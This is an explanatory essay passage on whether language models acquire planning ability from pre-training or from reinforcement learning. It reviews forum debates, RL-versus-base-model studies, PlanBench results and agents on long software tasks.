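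In *Goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass* (2024), habryka and dxu, two writers on the forum LessWrong, debate how much planning a model can learn this way. dxu's main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games. During training, the program explored 800 positions before each move, and its network learned to predict the result of that search. The network outputs only the next move, but dxu expects that it looks ahead to some extent when computing it. AlphaZero also plays better when it explores far more than 800 positions, so what it learned still works in longer searches. dxu thinks language models are very unlikely to learn reasoning that stops working beyond the length of their training texts.

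habryka replies that human thinking was shaped by feedback on results, often many steps later. Someone who keeps losing track of a long problem learns to restate it from time to time. A model sees only the restatements that people wrote down, at intervals that suited human memory. If the model loses track sooner than a person would, pre-training does nothing to correct this, and the model makes the same mistake every time.

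This is a good objection, and AlphaZero is a weaker precedent than it seems. Its network learned from a search that used the network, so the examples improved as the network did. It also learned from the results of games which positions were worth reaching. Human writing doesn't adapt to a language model's weaknesses in this way. The tenants' letters, for instance, show how people ask for a delay, but a tenant who wrote a better second letter after a refusal had information that the letters may not contain.

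habryka guesses that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to restate its problem. dxu answers that if so little training produces an ability, it is fair to say the base model had it all along.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes more sharply between language models and human planners. When a language model of the time writes something that forms part of a skilful plan, Byrnes thinks 99% of the explanation is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. A human planner acts because the action is part of a plan they want to carry out, and their wants come ultimately from past rewards. People also copy each other, but only when they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, but avoid it if a person they despise does. In pre-training,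 by contrast, seeing a word in some context directly makes the model more likely to write it there.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that in practice only imitation and consequentialism can explain an AI's impressive achievements. He uses "consequentialism" to mean wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that bring them about. Early humans had no examples of science or industry to copy, so Byrnes concludes that humanity invented them through consequentialism and that imitation alone will never take a model far beyond its training data.

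A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objects that people invent things, so a model that can't invent is imitating them badly. That would be a fault in the model rather than a limit on imitation. Byrnes also draws the division too sharply. To predict what a skilled planner will do in an unfamiliar situation, a model may have to do some of the planner's search. An observer does the same when predicting where the walker will go after a builder bricks up the gap in the wall.

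### Imitating someone who is still learning

Byrnes answers that models can imitate what a person knows much better than how the person came to know it. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) illustrates this with a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error over a million steps. Suppose we train a transformer to predict the program's moves at every stage of learning, then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may play well, but to imitate the learning, it would have to reproduce a million changes to the weights of the program's neural network using only its own hidden states. Byrnes considers this practically impossible.

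The same problem could limit long plans, because people learn a lot while carrying them out. Byrnes imagines a model that has never seen linear algebra and receives a textbook on it in the prompt. He predicts that the model couldn't build on the subject, however long it reasoned in writing. It would have to make sense of matrices and everything built on them from scratch at each token, with a fixed number of layers, whereas a student's brain changes over weeks of study.

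In reply, a commenter argues that a model can write notes to itself, such as where to look first the next time a bug appears. Once it has worked out a good explanation of a matrix, it can start from that explanation when generating later tokens. Byrnes objects that the notes only add to the textbook, which the model must again understand in one pass. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes that it can quickly understand, though perhaps inefficiently. Nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote.

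Models can imitate simpler kinds of learning. The agent that Lampinen and colleagues trained to predict an experimenter later discovered a new causal link. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a rule for choosing between slot machines by trying them out. The network trained on runs of 50 choices but kept learning up to the 100th choice. To follow such a rule, a network needs to keep only a few running totals in its hidden state. Byrnes accepts that models can imitate a small number of learning steps, so the disagreement is about how much learning they can imitate.

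### How reinforcement learning makes results count

Reinforcement learning lets the effects of a model's words influence its training. In a very simple version, the model writes many letters to landlords, somebody records the replies, and training continues on only the successful letters, with the same log loss as in pre-training. The replies therefore determine which text the model learns from. Landlords agree to the offer twice as often as to the reminder about payment, so each round doubles the odds that the model writes the offer rather than the reminder. The odds start at 3 to 7 and reach 6 to 7 after one round and 96 to 7 after five, which is a probability of 93%.

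Most current methods also learn from failures. In a basic form, the update after each letter is proportional to

(R − average R) × gradient of log P(the model's letter)

where R is the reward, here 1 if the landlord agrees and 0 otherwise. At the start, the average reward is 0.39. Letters with the offer earn 0.60 on average, so training makes them more likely. Letters about punctual payment earn 0.30, so training makes them less likely.

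In reinforcement learning, the reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the early ones. If a reader rewarded the carrot couplet for its rhyme, the model would become more likely to write "like a starving", because those words had led to "rabbit". Pre-training makes the same words more likely only because a poet wrote them. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards a model directly for preparing, even where human writers rarely do.

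However, a single reward for a whole letter doesn't show which words helped, so the model needs many attempts to find out. It also has to succeed sometimes. If landlords would always agree when a tenant offered to repair the roof, but the model made that offer only once in a million letters, it would probably never learn that the offer works.

### Whether it creates planning or draws it out

Byrnes uses partly invented odds to argue that most of a model's improvement comes from pre-training. Before any training, a model asked for a difficult proof might write a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pre-training might raise this to 0.1%, training on people's preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training accounts for about 95% of the improvement, slightly less than the 99% Byrnes gives. He concludes that post-training mostly favours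 some patterns from pre-training over others.

But an untrained model writes random characters, so most of the improvement on this scale comes from learning words, grammar and notation, and very little from learning to plan. The rise from 0.1% to 30% turns a model that almost always fails into one that is often useful, though it looks small on the same scale.

A better test is to give a base model many attempts and see whether it can solve the problems that the reinforcement-trained version solves. Yue and colleagues did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With enough attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more.

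Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on another 20. With one attempt per problem, it solves four on average, but with 256 it almost certainly solves all 80. Reinforcement learning then raises its chance to 90% on 60 of those 80 problems and lowers it to zero on the remaining 20 of the 80. The trained model solves 54 on average with one attempt per problem, but it can't solve more than 60 however many attempts it gets, whereas the base model could solve 80.

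Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods of the time did not produce fundamentally new reasoning. They suggest that the models may have explored too little, or needed several rounds of interaction with an environment to gain new experience. Both explanations concern how developers were using reinforcement learning, so better methods might still teach new kinds of planning.

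Other work from 2025 found that reinforcement learning can add abilities. In *ProRL*, researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so this wasn't a comparison with pure next-token prediction on human text.

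*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to planning. The researchers first taught a model several invented operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then taught it to combine them, and the skill extended to longer combinations. Next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect. The path-finding models of Wang and colleagues had struggled with a similar task, joining familiar steps in new ways.

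By 2026, developers were using much more reinforcement learning. One person who replied to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* reasonably argued that we may therefore learn little about current models from earlier studies. Byrnes himself had written in 2025 that the balance could change if developers used enough reinforcement learning.

### Habits that have to come first

Gandhi and colleagues show how much the result of reinforcement learning can depend on what the base model already does. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models the same way on Countdown puzzles. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already checked its results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward more often than Llama did.

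To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers briefly trained Llama on worked puzzles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. It did equally well when all the worked puzzles ended in wrong answers. Worked puzzles filled with meaningless placeholder text left it at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help. Before the added training, Llama evidently lacked a way of searching that reinforcement learning could improve.

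When the worked puzzles displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking but reduced the use of subgoals and working backward. Countdown puzzles are small enough to solve by trying one calculation after another, so a model can often succeed without planning in the ordinary sense. Training on results reinforces whatever method produces them, which may be trial and error.

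The experiment with mathematical web pages had a control. The researchers made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four habits and the other nearly free of them. Another model rewrote every document in both sets as a question, some reasoning and an answer, so the sets differed mainly in the habits. Llama caught up with Qwen only after training on the set rich in the habits. 8.3 million tokens is less than a millionth of a 10-trillion-token training set.

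These experiments favour a middle position, in which pre-training supplies knowledge and some habits of deliberation, and reinforcement learning makes the useful habits reliable. Reinforcement learning can probably also teach a model to combine familiar steps in ways it never managed before. Whether this training creates an ability or draws it out matters less than it seems, because a plan that a base model finds once in 10,000 attempts is of little use unless there is a way to identify it.

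### The claim that language models cannot plan

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced PlanBench in 2022 to test whether language models can plan. In its best-known puzzles, Blocksworld, a model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The model writes a list of moves, and a program checks whether they are legal and reach the goal.

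Early language models were bad at planning. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models cannot plan by themselves or reliably check their own plans. One reason they gave was that a model uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the problem. They recommended using models to suggest plans and separate programs to check them.

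PlanBench also has a disguised version of Blocksworld, which keeps the logic but replaces the names. For example, picking up a block becomes "attack", and putting it down becomes "succumb". A program that plans by searching doesn't care what the moves are called, so the disguise helps to reveal whether a model relies on familiar wording. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati published these results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024):

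| Model | Ordinary Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | about 35% | under 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 62.6% | under 5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, scores rose only on the ordinary version. One would expect this if the models had learned more about how people describe stacking blocks, but not how to search for a plan. o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, improved greatly on both versions, but its score was still 45 percentage points lower on the disguised version than on the ordinary one. Its score fell to 37.3% when the names were random strings, and to about 24% on ordinary puzzles that needed at least 20 moves.

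Later models did better on harder tests of the same kind. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Disguised names still lowered the score of every language model tested, but by less than in earlier studies. The claim that language models cannot plan was fairly accurate for early models on these puzzles, but it is no longer true.

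A drop in score doesn't prove that a model isn't planning, because unfamiliar names also make each step harder to track. People would probably be slower and make more mistakes if the action for lifting a block were called "attack".

PlanBench results can't show what models learn from next-token prediction alone. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had post-training too, so their failures aren't failures of base models. o1-preview differed from them in its reinforcement learning and in how much it wrote before answering, and either could have raised its scores. OpenAI hasn't released o1-preview's base model, so outside researchers can't let that model write as much before answering and compare the results.

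### Long software tasks

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, they have to understand unfamiliar code, divide the work into parts and change their approach when something fails. This is planning by any practical standard, but their success doesn't show that next-token prediction alone was enough to teach them to plan.

Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where a computer can run the code and reward what works. Agents also get feedback while they work, such as an error message when a change fails, so they don't need to foresee every problem. The software around the model may store notes, retry failed steps or divide the work among several copies of the model.

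A commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* uses such tasks to challenge Byrnes's argument. The commenter suggests that, ten years earlier, the same argument would have ruled out a transformer that could imitate eight hours of expert programming, which includes learning a new codebase. Byrnes responds that the model hardly needs to learn anything new. He argues that a person who had read two billion lines of code (about 100 years of continuous reading) could do the work by recombining what they already knew.

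Even if Byrnes is right about the knowledge, reinforcement learning may still determine whether an agent finishes a long task, because small errors compound, as in LeCun's objection. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a task of 500 steps, raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of finishing from 0.7% to 61%. Pre-training could therefore teach an agent nearly everything it needs to know and still leave it almost certain to fail. To measure what pre-training contributes, researchers would have to give a base model the same tools and time, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and count how many tasks it finishes.
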